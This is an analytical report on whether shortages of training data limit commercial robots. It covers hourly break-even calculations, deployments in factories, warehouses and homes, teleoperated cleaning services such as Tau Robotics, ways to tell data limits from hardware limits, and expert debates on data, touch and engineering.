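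Robots' slowness matters less than it seems to in videos because they can work longer hours than people. *Where autonomy works*, a survey of robot capabilities by the research institute Epoch AI, finds that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but could work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot at 40% of a person's speed does as much as the person does in eight hours, and one at a tenth of the speed does two hours' worth. Charging can reduce this advantage because continuous work requires more than one robot. According to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, the humanoid Figure 03 works for four to five hours per charge while a second robot waits to take over.

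### When a robot pays for itself

A simple estimate of what a robot earns its owner per working hour is

$$M = s\,w - \frac{K}{H} - f\,c$$

Here $w$ is a worker's hourly cost, $s$ is the robot's speed as a fraction of the worker's, $K$ is the robot's lifetime cost, $H$ is the number of hours it works in that lifetime, $f$ is the number of interventions per hour, and $c$ is the cost of each intervention.

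All the inputs in this example are assumptions. A worker costs $25 an hour. The robot works at 60% of the worker's speed and takes 12 seconds per cycle. It costs $100,000, including installation and repairs, and runs 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, for three years, or 12,000 hours in total. Each failure takes a worker three minutes to fix, which costs $1.25. At 99% success, the robot does $15.00 worth of work an hour. Subtracting $8.33 for the robot and $3.75 for the worker's time leaves $2.92 an hour.

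| Change from the example | Margin per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $2.92 |
| 99.9% success | $6.29 |
| 95% success | −$12.08 |
| Half the speed, with a 24-second cycle | −$2.71 |
| 6,000 working hours instead of 12,000 | −$5.42 |
| Each intervention costs $10 | −$23.33 |
| The worker costs $5 an hour | −$6.08 |

The robot breaks even at a success rate of 98.2%. The true threshold is a little higher because the formula leaves out the output lost while the robot waits for help. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of an intervention, which is why a robot that drops parcels can be profitable while one that drops wine glasses is not.

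Six thousand hours could mean one shift a day for three years, or two shifts a day for 18 months. The shorter life is plausible. Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) announced the end of the Figure 02 fleet in September 2026, a year after some of those robots had worked in a car plant. The company no longer considered them worth maintaining alongside its newer model.

The same calculation gives a rough value for training data. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves about $3.40 an hour, or $40,500 over the life of one robot. Ten robots doing the same job would justify spending $405,000, which buys about 2,900 hours of teleoperation at the top Chinese price of 1,000 yuan an hour. One robot doing a job that no other robot does would justify only 290 hours. Data is therefore hardest to pay for in jobs that differ from one customer to the next, which also need the most data.

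### Sorting jobs by variety

| Kind of job | What stays the same | What the recordings must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | The object, the place and the movement | Small errors in position, and the faults of one machine |
| Varied objects in a fixed place | The place and the basic movement | Shapes, weights, packaging and ways of lying in a bin |
| Varied places | The list of chores | Layouts, furniture, lighting and people walking past |
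| Private homes | Very little | All of the above, plus each household's belongings and habits |

**Fixed tasks.** At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure 02 humanoids put sheet-metal parts in place for welding. BMW Group (2026) says they supported production of more than 30,000 X3 cars over ten months in 2025. This shows the robots could keep up in a working factory, but BMW gives no success rate or number of interventions, and it is unclear from "supported" how much of the work they did. The battery maker CATL now uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. Epoch AI reports that the company claims 99% reliability at human speed, but doesn't give the number of robots.

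A shortage of data seldom limits robots in this group of jobs, because learning one movement in one place takes few recordings. But the robot has to compete with classical automation, and Epoch AI argues that purpose-built machines will outperform a robot that has learned only a single task.

BMW has since given the newer Figure 03 a job that fixed motions can't handle. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to put each one in the correct slot of a trolley so that the parts reach the assembly line in the right order. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* explains that parts shift, turn or hide one another on the way, so the robot has to look and correct its movements each time. BMW told Automotive Logistics that it is still validating the job and has no target number of robots to announce.

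Most of the paid work for learning robots involves handling **varied objects in a fixed place**. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows goods as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers for customers such as Gap, though a worker has to bring it to the right spot. Epoch AI estimates that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%, but it bases this on interviews with roboticists rather than on logs.

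Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Over 12,000 hours that is $25 to $42 an hour, so by the calculation above it has to do the work of 1 to 1.7 people to break even. That is plausible, because it appears to unload faster than a person.

Folding cloth can also belong in this group if the pieces are alike. At Monster Laundry, a robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, or about 2,200 a day, and 99% passed the quality check. It is less clear whether packing orders belongs here. The best shift reported for Ultra's warehouse robots, which run on Physical Intelligence's models, still needed remote help for 3.6% of the work. Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters have the longest record.

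Humanoids are not yet competitive at handling parcels. In an uncut hour of video, a Figure robot handled packages with about 95% accuracy at roughly a quarter of a worker's speed. If labour costs $25 an hour, the robot's work is worth $6.25 an hour, less than the cost of the robot in the example even if it never failed. Figure has also livestreamed three robots sorting packages for 24 hours. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* cites a roboticist who saw the robots place packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and knock one off the belt. The roboticist also pointed out that the robots were doing only a small part of a sorting centre's work.

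**Varied places.** Loki Robotics runs wheeled cleaning robots on campuses and in company offices. It claims that they have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, and that many unusual situations needed remote control. There is little public data on how well the robots clean. Epoch AI found that Loki's robot took out the rubbish about ten times slower than a person, which makes an hour of that work worth $2.50. The robot has only one arm and can't tie the bag.

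How much data a job in this group needs depends on how alike the workplaces are. A hotel with 200 identical rooms is almost a fixed place, and one set of recordings could serve every room. A shop that rearranges its shelves every week is harder to cover because its layout keeps changing. A robot company would do well to start with chains that fit out every branch the same way.

**Private homes.** The best recent figures come from trials rather than paid work. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of attempts at household tasks in 30 homes it had not seen before. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and partial completion did not count. At that rate, a household that asked for five such chores would get all five done about one time in eighteen. A version trained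 without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9% of attempts, which is some of the clearest evidence of how much such recordings can help in unfamiliar places.

The Chinese company X Square probably runs the largest paid home service. It has sent robots to more than 1,000 households in Shenzhen and Beijing, according to Sina's *旧金山机器人公司Tau Robotics保洁200元/小时，背后竟是真人远程操控？* (2026; roughly, "Tau Robotics' cleaning at 200 yuan an hour: is a real person steering?"). The article is self-published and draws on other reports, so its figures are less certain than a company's own. The robots put away shoes, clear rubbish from tables and clean up after pets without remote control, but they work alongside a human cleaner. The reported price in Shenzhen is a little over 20 yuan an hour, about what a Chinese data centre pays a teleoperator.

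Other home robots are at an earlier stage. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that the first 100 of GigaAI's SeeLight S1 robots have entered household testing. One served a breakfast of bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes, but in a model apartment. 1X sells its Neo humanoid for $20,000 or $500 a month. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried Neo in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously. For harder chores, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over the robot and its cameras (Fortune, 2025). If Neo saved its owner an hour a day, the subscription would cost about $17 per hour saved.

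A home robot can work more slowly than a factory robot because it can do the laundry while the owner is out, and the owner can refold a bad shirt. Epoch AI thinks a robot that could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. Another estimate puts the threshold for home use at 95%. Both figures are below the 98.2% that the packing robot needs to break even, but the home robot has to reach them with objects and in rooms that are not in its training data.

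### Where China's humanoids go

China shipped 23,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. Zhu Kai of the Shijingshan training centre in Beijing told The Standard that fewer than 5% of them (under 1,150) can do practical work on a factory production line, and he mainly blamed a shortage of good real-world data. His centre exists to produce such data, so he has an interest in that explanation. The Standard's report includes no test or survey to support his estimate.

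Zhu does not say where the other 22,000 or so go, and nobody has published a full breakdown. Some go to data collection, which provided almost half of the manufacturer Leju's humanoid revenue in 2025. China's 70 or so collection centres would hold only 7,000 humanoids even if each had 100, which is probably too many for most, and many of those robots would have shipped before 2026. Laboratories also buy humanoids, and other companies use some to provide services. Sina reports that the American cleaning company Tau Robotics builds on hardware from the Chinese maker Unitree.

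Barclays puts the number of humanoids deployed in 2025 at 15,000, 90% of them in industrial settings such as manufacturing and warehousing, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. This seems to contradict Zhu's estimate, but the two cover different periods, and Barclays' figure is not only for China. Both can also be right if many of the robots in factories are there for trials, demonstrations or training. The number of robots a company has shipped to factories is therefore of little use to an investor, and the hours of production work they do there are a better measure.

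### Robots with a person at the controls

Tau Robotics began renting out humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco at the end of July 2026. The pilot was open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour, compared with $60 to $80 for a local cleaner. The robots vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. A remote technician in virtual-reality goggles sees through the robot's cameras and does much of the steering. Alex Koch, the chief executive, says in Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* that current AI can't fully control a humanoid on its own.

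Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises what happened when a reporter from MIT Technology Review booked a robot cleaning without at first disclosing that they were a reporter. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment, and did not charge for the visit. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. For beds and laundry, the remote operator makes the movements while wearing sensors, and the robot copies them.

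Tau's cleaning service doesn't yet cover its costs. Sina puts hardware wear at about $7 an hour and the operator's pay at $25 to $28, so Tau would lose $2 to $5 on every $30 hour before paying for transport, repairs or engineers. The $7 estimate is realistic only if the robots are busy. Each costs $50,000 to make, which would take more than 7,000 hours to recover at that rate, and by November Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. The robots' price advantage over human cleaners is also smaller than the hourly rate suggests. The reporter found them thorough but slow, and if they work at half a cleaner's speed, paying $30 an hour for a robot is equivalent to paying a person $60 an hour.

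Tau now charges $60 for a weekly visit with two robots, or $100 for a single visit. If visits still last an hour, a weekly customer pays the same $30 per robot.

The way out is for each operator to look after several robots. If a robot works alone for a share $a$ of the time, the cost per robot-hour is

$$C = h + w_o\,(1 - a)$$

where $h$ is the hardware cost and $w_o$ is the operator's hourly pay. With $h$ at $7 and $w_o$ at $26.50, Tau would cover these two costs at $30 an hour once the robots worked alone 13% of the time. To leave $15 an hour for everything else, they would have to work alone 70% of the time. The true figure is higher, because two robots will sometimes need the same operator at once.

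It is unclear how close Tau is to cleaning without human help. Koch told CBS News in August that mostly humans decide where the robot vacuums. In November his co-founder, Cornelia Weinzierl, said it could vacuum and mop without human help. Either the robots improved quickly, or they can vacuum once someone has shown them where. A buyer or investor considering any such service should ask how many minutes of each hour a person steers, and how many robots one operator handles. The same questions are unanswered for rivals such as Gatsby, another San Francisco company that sends humanoids to clean apartments, which Geekspin covers in *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*.

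The service looks much better as a way to collect data. The robot's cameras film all of the work, and Tau trains its models on the video. In China, an hour of recorded teleoperation sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan ($70 to $140) and usually shows a staged room. Tau's customers pay for most of the operator's time, so by Sina's figures an hour recorded in a lived-in home costs the company a few dollars plus overheads. The recordings include beds and laundry, which are scarce in other training data.

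Tau has collected little data so far. A couple of hundred one-hour visits would produce 200 to 400 hours of recordings, about as much as the DROID dataset of 2024, and all from one city. Koch aims for 1,000 cleanings a week by 2027. With two robots per visit, that would produce about 100,000 hours a year, more than four times the hours of teleoperation that NVIDIA used for GR00T 2. But Tau has averaged roughly 14 cleanings a week since it launched, so it would need to increase that number about seventyfold.

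Customers also give up some privacy. Ken Goldberg told CBS News that the cameras may film receipts and bills, and Sina notes that as of August Tau had not published detailed terms for how it uses the data. Koch replies that Tau owns the cameras, network and computers and has full control over the recordings. That reduces the risk of a leak through a supplier, but his reply doesn't cover how long Tau keeps the video.

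Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. Goldberg thinks robots will need another decade before they can do such work effectively.

### What keeps the most valuable jobs out of reach

**Rare events.** In a private home, each mishap may be rare while mishaps in general are common. Suppose that 500 different things can go wrong with a chore, from a jammed drawer to a cat on the bed, and that each happens once in 10,000 chores. About 5% of chores then include one of them. The chance that a particular mishap is missing from a set of $n$ recorded chores is

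$$(1 - 0.0001)^{n}$$

A record of 10,000 chores would include no examples of about 185 of the 500 mishaps, or 37%. Getting an average of 20 examples of each mishap would take 200,000 chores, or 50,000 hours at 15 minutes per chore. That is about twice the teleoperation time used to train GR00T 2. Broad pretraining may reduce the hours needed.

Some rare events are also expensive. An accident that costs $5,000 and happens once in 1,000 working hours adds an average of $5 an hour, which is more than the packing robot's margin. In a home, a tap left running can damage a neighbour's ceiling and lead to an insurance claim. Epoch AI names cooking as the household task with the widest gap between demonstrations and the full job, partly because a mistimed step can't be undone and the worst failures are dangerous.

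**Work that depends on touch.** Electricians and plumbers rely heavily on touch, which the large sources of training data capture poorly. Robots can still learn individual tasks with enough practice. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a robot plugged in four kinds of rigid connector without failing, but took 27 seconds for each.

Robots have much more trouble applying such a skill to something new. Physical Intelligence's robot can turn a key in two particular locks, about five times slower than a person, and Epoch AI found no demonstration with other locks. Epoch AI also found that no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC case, where the robot can hardly see the sockets and has to thread soft cables through narrow gaps. Electricians face a slightly different version of that problem in every building. Goldberg told The Robot Report in 2025 that he considers the trades very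 safe from robots for a long time.

**Soft materials.** Recordings of one crumpled towel cover only a few of the shapes the next one can take. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* notes that there is no single correct place to grasp a towel, and that a slight slip of a finger can make it bunch up or fall. Developers have coped by limiting robots to uniform items. Dyna's 99% success rate was for commercial towels. Physical Intelligence has reported success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans. Its robot takes at least ten times as long as a person to fold those harder items, and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. A laundry that charges for mixed family washing would get at most $2.50 worth of work an hour from such a robot, even if it folded every item correctly.

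Care work combines all of these difficulties. Tau is considering home health care as a later use for its robots. Helping someone out of bed means handling a body and loose clothing by feel, and the rare event to prepare for is a fall. A company can glue sheets of cardboard together to record how its packing robot should handle them, but it can't let patients fall to collect similar data. Goldberg also warns that today's humanoids are heavy, can fall over and may thrash about as they get up.

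## Telling a data shortage from other limits

A robot that drops one towel in five may need more training data. It may instead have a gripper that is too smooth, a camera that can't see the hem, or an arm that lags behind its commands. Companies that sell data have a reason to blame a shortage of data, so a buyer should test that explanation before paying for more.

### Putting a person at the controls

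The quickest test is to have a skilled operator do the job by teleoperating the robot. If the operator succeeds, the arms and hands are good enough, and the problem is probably in the policy or its training. The idea is older than robot foundation models. Workplace Insight's *A robot can do amazing things* (2019) describes a roboticist's claim that the lab's robot could do a desk job if someone teleoperated it, but says there is little evidence that robots have the mechanical features for that.

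The operator should work under the same conditions as the policy, seeing only the robot's camera images and keeping to the customer's time limit. An operator who watches the robot directly may succeed even when its cameras show too little to do the task. The test also needs enough attempts, because 20 successes in a row support only a success rate above about 86%. It can't show whether the gripper will last a year.

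An operator's failure is harder to interpret, because the controls may have caused it. In the study of 96 robots that packed phone boxes, the trained policy did better than people steering the robots. If an operator fails, the tester should try another set of controls before concluding that the robot can't do the task.

Sometimes a robot fails a task because of an obvious hardware limit. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes a robot that could not turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. It also could not peel an orange until the company gave it a tool. More training data would not have helped with either task.

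### Changing one thing at a time

If the robot is capable of the job, the next step is to keep the model fixed and vary the data. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning from human demonstrations, trains the same network with the same settings twice, once on robot data alone and once with human demonstrations added, so the difference in success rate is the effect of the added data. The developer should also keep the data fixed and vary the model. Xiaomi tried both and found that more data and a larger model each helped.

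| More varied data | A different model | Most likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Doesn't help | Data |
| Doesn't help | Helps | The model |
| Helps | Helps | Both, so compare the cost per point gained |
| Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Hardware, sensors or control, or something all the recordings lack |

Small trials can easily put a robot in the wrong row. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

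$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

attempts. Telling 50% from 70% takes about 90 attempts with each version, and telling 60% from 70% takes about 350. Many of the robot trials behind published claims are far smaller.

A plateau in performance also doesn't prove that there is enough data. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, found that performance on long tasks with soft objects levelled off as they added demonstrations. The models may have been unable to use the extra demonstrations, or the demonstrations may all have lacked the same thing, such as touch data or variety.

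The controller, the software that turns the policy's commands into motor torques, needs the same kind of test. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) tested one policy, trained on handheld gripper data, at two controller stiffnesses, 1,600 and 800 newtons per metre. When an object stops the gripper one centimetre short of its commanded position, the gripper pushes with 16 newtons at the higher stiffness and eight at the lower. The lower stiffness cut the success rate from 44% to 24%, with the same policy and data. A developer who had tried only that setting might have mistaken the problem for a data shortage and ordered more demonstrations.

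Data also mattered in that study. The full system, which added teleoperated demonstrations for the phases that needed them, reached 76%, compared with 28% when the stiffness changed at the same moments without those demonstrations. The same problem arises with humanoids, and *LocoManiLab* argues that benchmark scores should come with details of the controller used.

### Sorting failures by cause

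Recordings of failures can narrow the search further. A robot may go wrong several times in one recording, so *Failing Forward* (2026) treats the earliest meaningful failure as the root cause. If a robot grips a cup off-centre, tilts it and spills the water, that counts as one grasping error. For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), experts reviewed 500 recordings, ten for each of 50 tasks. Their failure categories included bad navigation, collisions, confused objects and steps in the wrong order.

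In *Failing Forward*, a vision-language model labelled 424 video segments from 150 failed episodes, and people corrected the labels. Failed grasps were the largest group, and in 22.6% of cases the robot attempted no action at all. (The paper's table calls all 424 "episodes", so the percentages probably describe single attempts.)

These labels describe what went wrong but not why. Too few demonstrations can cause a failed grasp, but each kind of failure has other possible causes that are easy to check.

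| What the recording shows | Possible cause other than data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The jaws close beside the object | A camera has moved, or its images arrive late | Put the object where it was in a demonstration and replay the commands |
| The object slips out of a good grasp | Smooth or weak jaws | Have an operator carry the same object |
| The robot stops or repeats itself | A software fault or a joint at its limit | Read the controller's log for that moment |
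| The robot takes the wrong object | An ambiguous instruction | Reword it and try again |
| Failures occur only with new objects or in new rooms | Different lighting or reflections | Restore the old lighting, then add recordings of the new objects |

The last pattern is the strongest sign of a data shortage, especially if an hour of new recordings fixes it.

Comparing failures across models also helps. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested several policies on one low-cost arm. The vision-language-action models lost track of the task's state less often than ACT, a policy without language pretraining, but all the policies had unsteady grasps. A fault that appears in every model suggests a problem with the arm or with demonstrations that the models share. Having an operator control the same arm could help distinguish between these two causes.

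### Whether data will solve robotics

Researchers also disagree about what limits the field as a whole. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Many roboticists expect the same in their field. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a post by a writer who used to favour systems built from separate modules, concludes that data will solve robotics "eventually". The writer credits cheap robot arms and handheld grippers, which let far more people collect recordings, but expects that robots will have to learn from their own practice in the end.

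In May 2025, six roboticists debated the question at a conference in Atlanta, with Goldberg as moderator. *Science Robotics* published their arguments that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). The opposing side spoke for "models", meaning mathematical descriptions of physics and other built-in structure, not neural networks.

| Speaker | Side | Main argument |
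|---|---|---|
| Daniela Rus, MIT | Data | Equations suit controlled settings, but the real world is messy |
| Russ Tedrake, MIT | Data | With enough demonstrations, robots recover from errors in ways nobody programmed |
| Animesh Garg, Georgia Tech | Data | Data gives a divided field a common foundation, and theory can follow |
| Aude Billard, EPFL | Models | Only data with new information helps, so sheer scale is wasteful |
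| Leslie Kaelbling, MIT | Models | Without models, a system may work until it suddenly doesn't |
| Frank Park, Seoul National University | Models | Handling 99-odd percent of cases still leaves rare catastrophes |

The line-up doesn't show how many experts hold each view, because the speakers argued assigned sides and moved towards their own views later (Grassmann, 2025, *Will Data Solve Robotics?*). Grassmann adds that all six respect hybrid approaches, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes Garg as a supporter of combining the two.

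Much of the disagreement is about rare events. Rus's group puts sensors on volunteers as they cook, partly to record what people do when an ingredient slips. Park thinks systems trained on data will still fail in such cases. Both recordings and equations can miss a rare event, because it may not happen while someone is recording, or no one may think to include its cause in the equations. Simulated data has elements of both approaches, since its examples come from a physics model.

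Others doubt that language models are a good guide. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Viola Zhou of Rest of World that using teleoperation and first-person video to build robots for arbitrary surroundings is "not a super-crazy idea" but "just very unproven". That fits the scaling results so far, which show steady gains on limited sets of tasks but not a robot that can work anywhere. In *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs*, Cheng reports the stronger view of Luo Jianlan, chief scientist at AgiBot, that robotics needs its own route, with data standards and real-world deployment among the main barriers.

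### Goldberg's case for engineering

Goldberg accepts Sutton's argument in the long run and expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually. But because he estimates the data gap at 100,000 years, he doubts that the public or investors will wait. He would therefore combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", so that robots can start paid work and collect data as they do it.

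In a parcel sorter, for example, a neural network could choose where to grip, because parcels vary too much for hand-written rules. A motion planner would then calculate a path that avoids the walls of the bin. The planner needs only the geometry of the arm and its surroundings, not demonstrations. Engineers can test each module separately, find the one that failed and replace it. With a single end-to-end network, correcting one fault means retraining and then checking that everything else still works.

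Goldberg's best evidence comes from his own company, Ambi Robotics, so he has a stake in the argument. He also cites Waymo, but says only that he has been told it combines the two approaches. More recent support comes from the simulated tests in which GPT-6 Astra, using programmed tools for geometry and motion, beat policies trained on thousands of hours of demonstrations.

The main drawback of modules is the engineering time they take. In Physical Intelligence's account of robots at work, a customer that packs orders argues that vision-language-action models improve with more data "rather than engineering hours". It reports that success and throughput rose with each new generation of the company's models. If the robots stayed the same, their hardware had not been what limited performance. Modules also work best where engineers can describe the job in advance, which is easier for a parcel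 in a bin than for a crumpled shirt.

### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. He argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that learning succeeded with speech, images and text only because people had already worked out how to represent them. Speech systems, for instance, cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using techniques that draw heavily on telephone engineering. People have no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch.

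Brooks concludes that video of moving hands can't contain enough information to teach dexterity, because human hands depend heavily on touch. He cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a film from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes four times as long. Brooks also suspects that policies learn the wrong thing, because they map each sensation directly to an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

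Readers raised two good objections under the essay. The first was that language models learned to write without any experience of the things words describe, which many people had thought impossible. The second was that a person who suddenly loses a sense is weak evidence about a machine that learned without it. In reply to a similar point about a woman born without touch, Brooks described how people reach into a bag, recognise objects they can't see and pull out the right one, a task that cameras outside the bag can't help with.

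A test soon came from 15 everyday tasks for humanoids that Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at the warehouse robot company Robust.AI, had proposed. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* includes using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. Holson expected the tasks to take years, but Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. He had thought that some needed force feedback or hands with many fingers. In a passage quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admits he was wrong, because the robot had used "pure vision and pincer grippers".

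This counts against the strongest form of Brooks's claim, since he told a reader that his argument was about whether robots could learn such tasks at all, not about speed. But the average success rate was only 52%, far too low for most paid work, and touch sensing might raise it. The results also don't show that training on human video alone works, which was the approach Brooks mainly criticized. Physical Intelligence started with a model already pretrained on large-scale robot data, then post-trained it with less than nine hours of data for most tasks. An ordinary vision-language model fine-tuned for comparison completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress.

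Cameras can also detect some contact indirectly. Tao and colleagues built a robot with soft fingers that bend visibly when they press on something, and its wrist cameras film the bending. But a slight slip may not change a finger's shape enough to see, and the method fails if the object hides the finger.

Some companies are relying on touch instead. In *Introducing Instinct*, Lin and Sun (2026) say that robots from their company, Dexterity, place items entirely by feel in commercial use, taking a median of 4.55 seconds. This suggests that touch is practical in production. Testing whether it is necessary would require running the same robot on the same job with its touch sensors switched off.

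### Teaching an agent instead of retraining a policy

Whenever a robot running an end-to-end policy meets an unfamiliar object, developers have to collect more data, train again and check that the new training hasn't damaged older skills. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) calls this the "retraining tax" and proposes avoiding much of the data collection by changing where a robot stores what it learns.

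In this design, GPT-6 Astra watches a few demonstrations and works out what each stage achieves, such as holding a bowl securely. It saves each stage as a "skill block", which records the intended change, when the block applies, the strategy, the tools that can carry it out, how to check the result and what to try if it fails. The block contains no fixed path, so software calculates the movements from the current scene each time the robot uses it. Blocks that pass their checks go into a library, and notes on failures and repairs go into a separate memory, while the parameters of the neural networks stay fixed.

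Nie and colleagues predict that teaching will get cheaper as the library grows:

$$D_{\text{teach}}(X) = D_{\infty} + B X^{-\beta}$$

$D_{\text{teach}}$ is the time a person spends teaching a new task, and $X$ is the amount of past experience the robot can still reuse. $D_{\infty}$ is the teaching time that no amount of experience removes, and $B$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. If $D_{\infty}$ were zero and $\beta$ were 0.5, four times as much reusable experience would halve the teaching time. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, along with a matching one for errors, and describe how to test it. Nobody has yet shown that the curve holds.

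The system succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and 92.4% on a harder version that alters the scenes. The 99.9% is less impressive given that a fine-tuned vision-language-action model had already reached 97.1% on LIBERO, according to Zhang and colleagues. The 92.4% is better evidence that the blocks still work when scenes change.

The design reduces the need for robot data but doesn't remove it. The agent could complete some tasks with no teaching, though not reliably. It also depends on other software to grasp and move objects, and that software may include policies trained on demonstrations. Because an agent that stops to reason is slow and expensive, the researchers suggest later training a fast policy on its successful runs. If that works, the agent would be another way to collect data.

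### Cost, durability, safety and integration

Even a well-trained robot may not be commercially viable. **Hardware cost** is the weakest of the rival explanations, because prices have fallen quickly. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* puts a four-armed research kit at a little over $30,000, about what a single arm used to cost. Tao and colleagues' wheeled humanoid costs less than $15,000 in parts. The packing robot in the earlier example would lose $3.75 an hour at a 95% success rate even if the robot itself were free, because people would spend so much time fixing its mistakes. Price matters more once a robot is reliable, or where wages are low.

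**Durability** is a stronger explanation for hands with fingers. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why factories rely on suction cups and two-jawed grippers. But wear can't explain why robots with sturdy two-jawed grippers still struggle with mixed laundry. Buyers should ask how many hours a hand works between repairs, and whether the policy needs new recordings after the hand is replaced.

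**Safety approval** mainly limits walking robots that share space with people. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-sized one. Doubling a humanoid's height while keeping its proportions makes it eight times as heavy, and its weight falls twice as far, so a fall releases 16 times the energy. Brooks doesn't expect regulators to certify full-sized walking robots for work among people until someone designs a safer way of walking. He has an interest in that view because his company makes wheeled robots, but the energy calculation holds regardless.

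A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, replied that factories can already separate robots from people, as they do with industrial arms. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a humanoid that could safely leave its enclosure in a factory. So safety approval doesn't explain slow progress in factories where robots are fenced off from people, but it could delay care work for years even if the training data existed.

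**Integration** means getting the robot, its software and the customer's equipment to work together. Tao and colleagues argue that teams usually develop the parts separately, and that the mismatches limit the whole robot. In their example, steering a wheeled base nudges the body, so a small correction jerks the hand during precise work. In a failure log, the jerk could look like the result of a badly trained policy. Psiris and colleagues add that large models respond slowly and make faults hard to trace.

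Two robots of the same model can differ enough to affect how well a policy works. In the study of stiffness settings, a teleoperated policy succeeded in 93.3% of attempts at inserting a pipe, but it did worse on a second arm of the same type. The researchers point to small differences in calibration, control and set-up. They then took the policy trained on handheld data and added 50 demonstrations from the second arm, which took about 15 minutes to record. Early results suggest that this can recover much of the lost performance. The extra time per robot is small, provided the customer knows to plan for it.

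Engineering work at the customer's site can cost far more. If connecting one packing robot to a production line cost an extra $50,000, that would add $4.17 an hour over a working life of 12,000 hours, more than the robot's $2.92 margin. Spread over ten identical robots on similar lines, the same work would add about 42 cents an hour.
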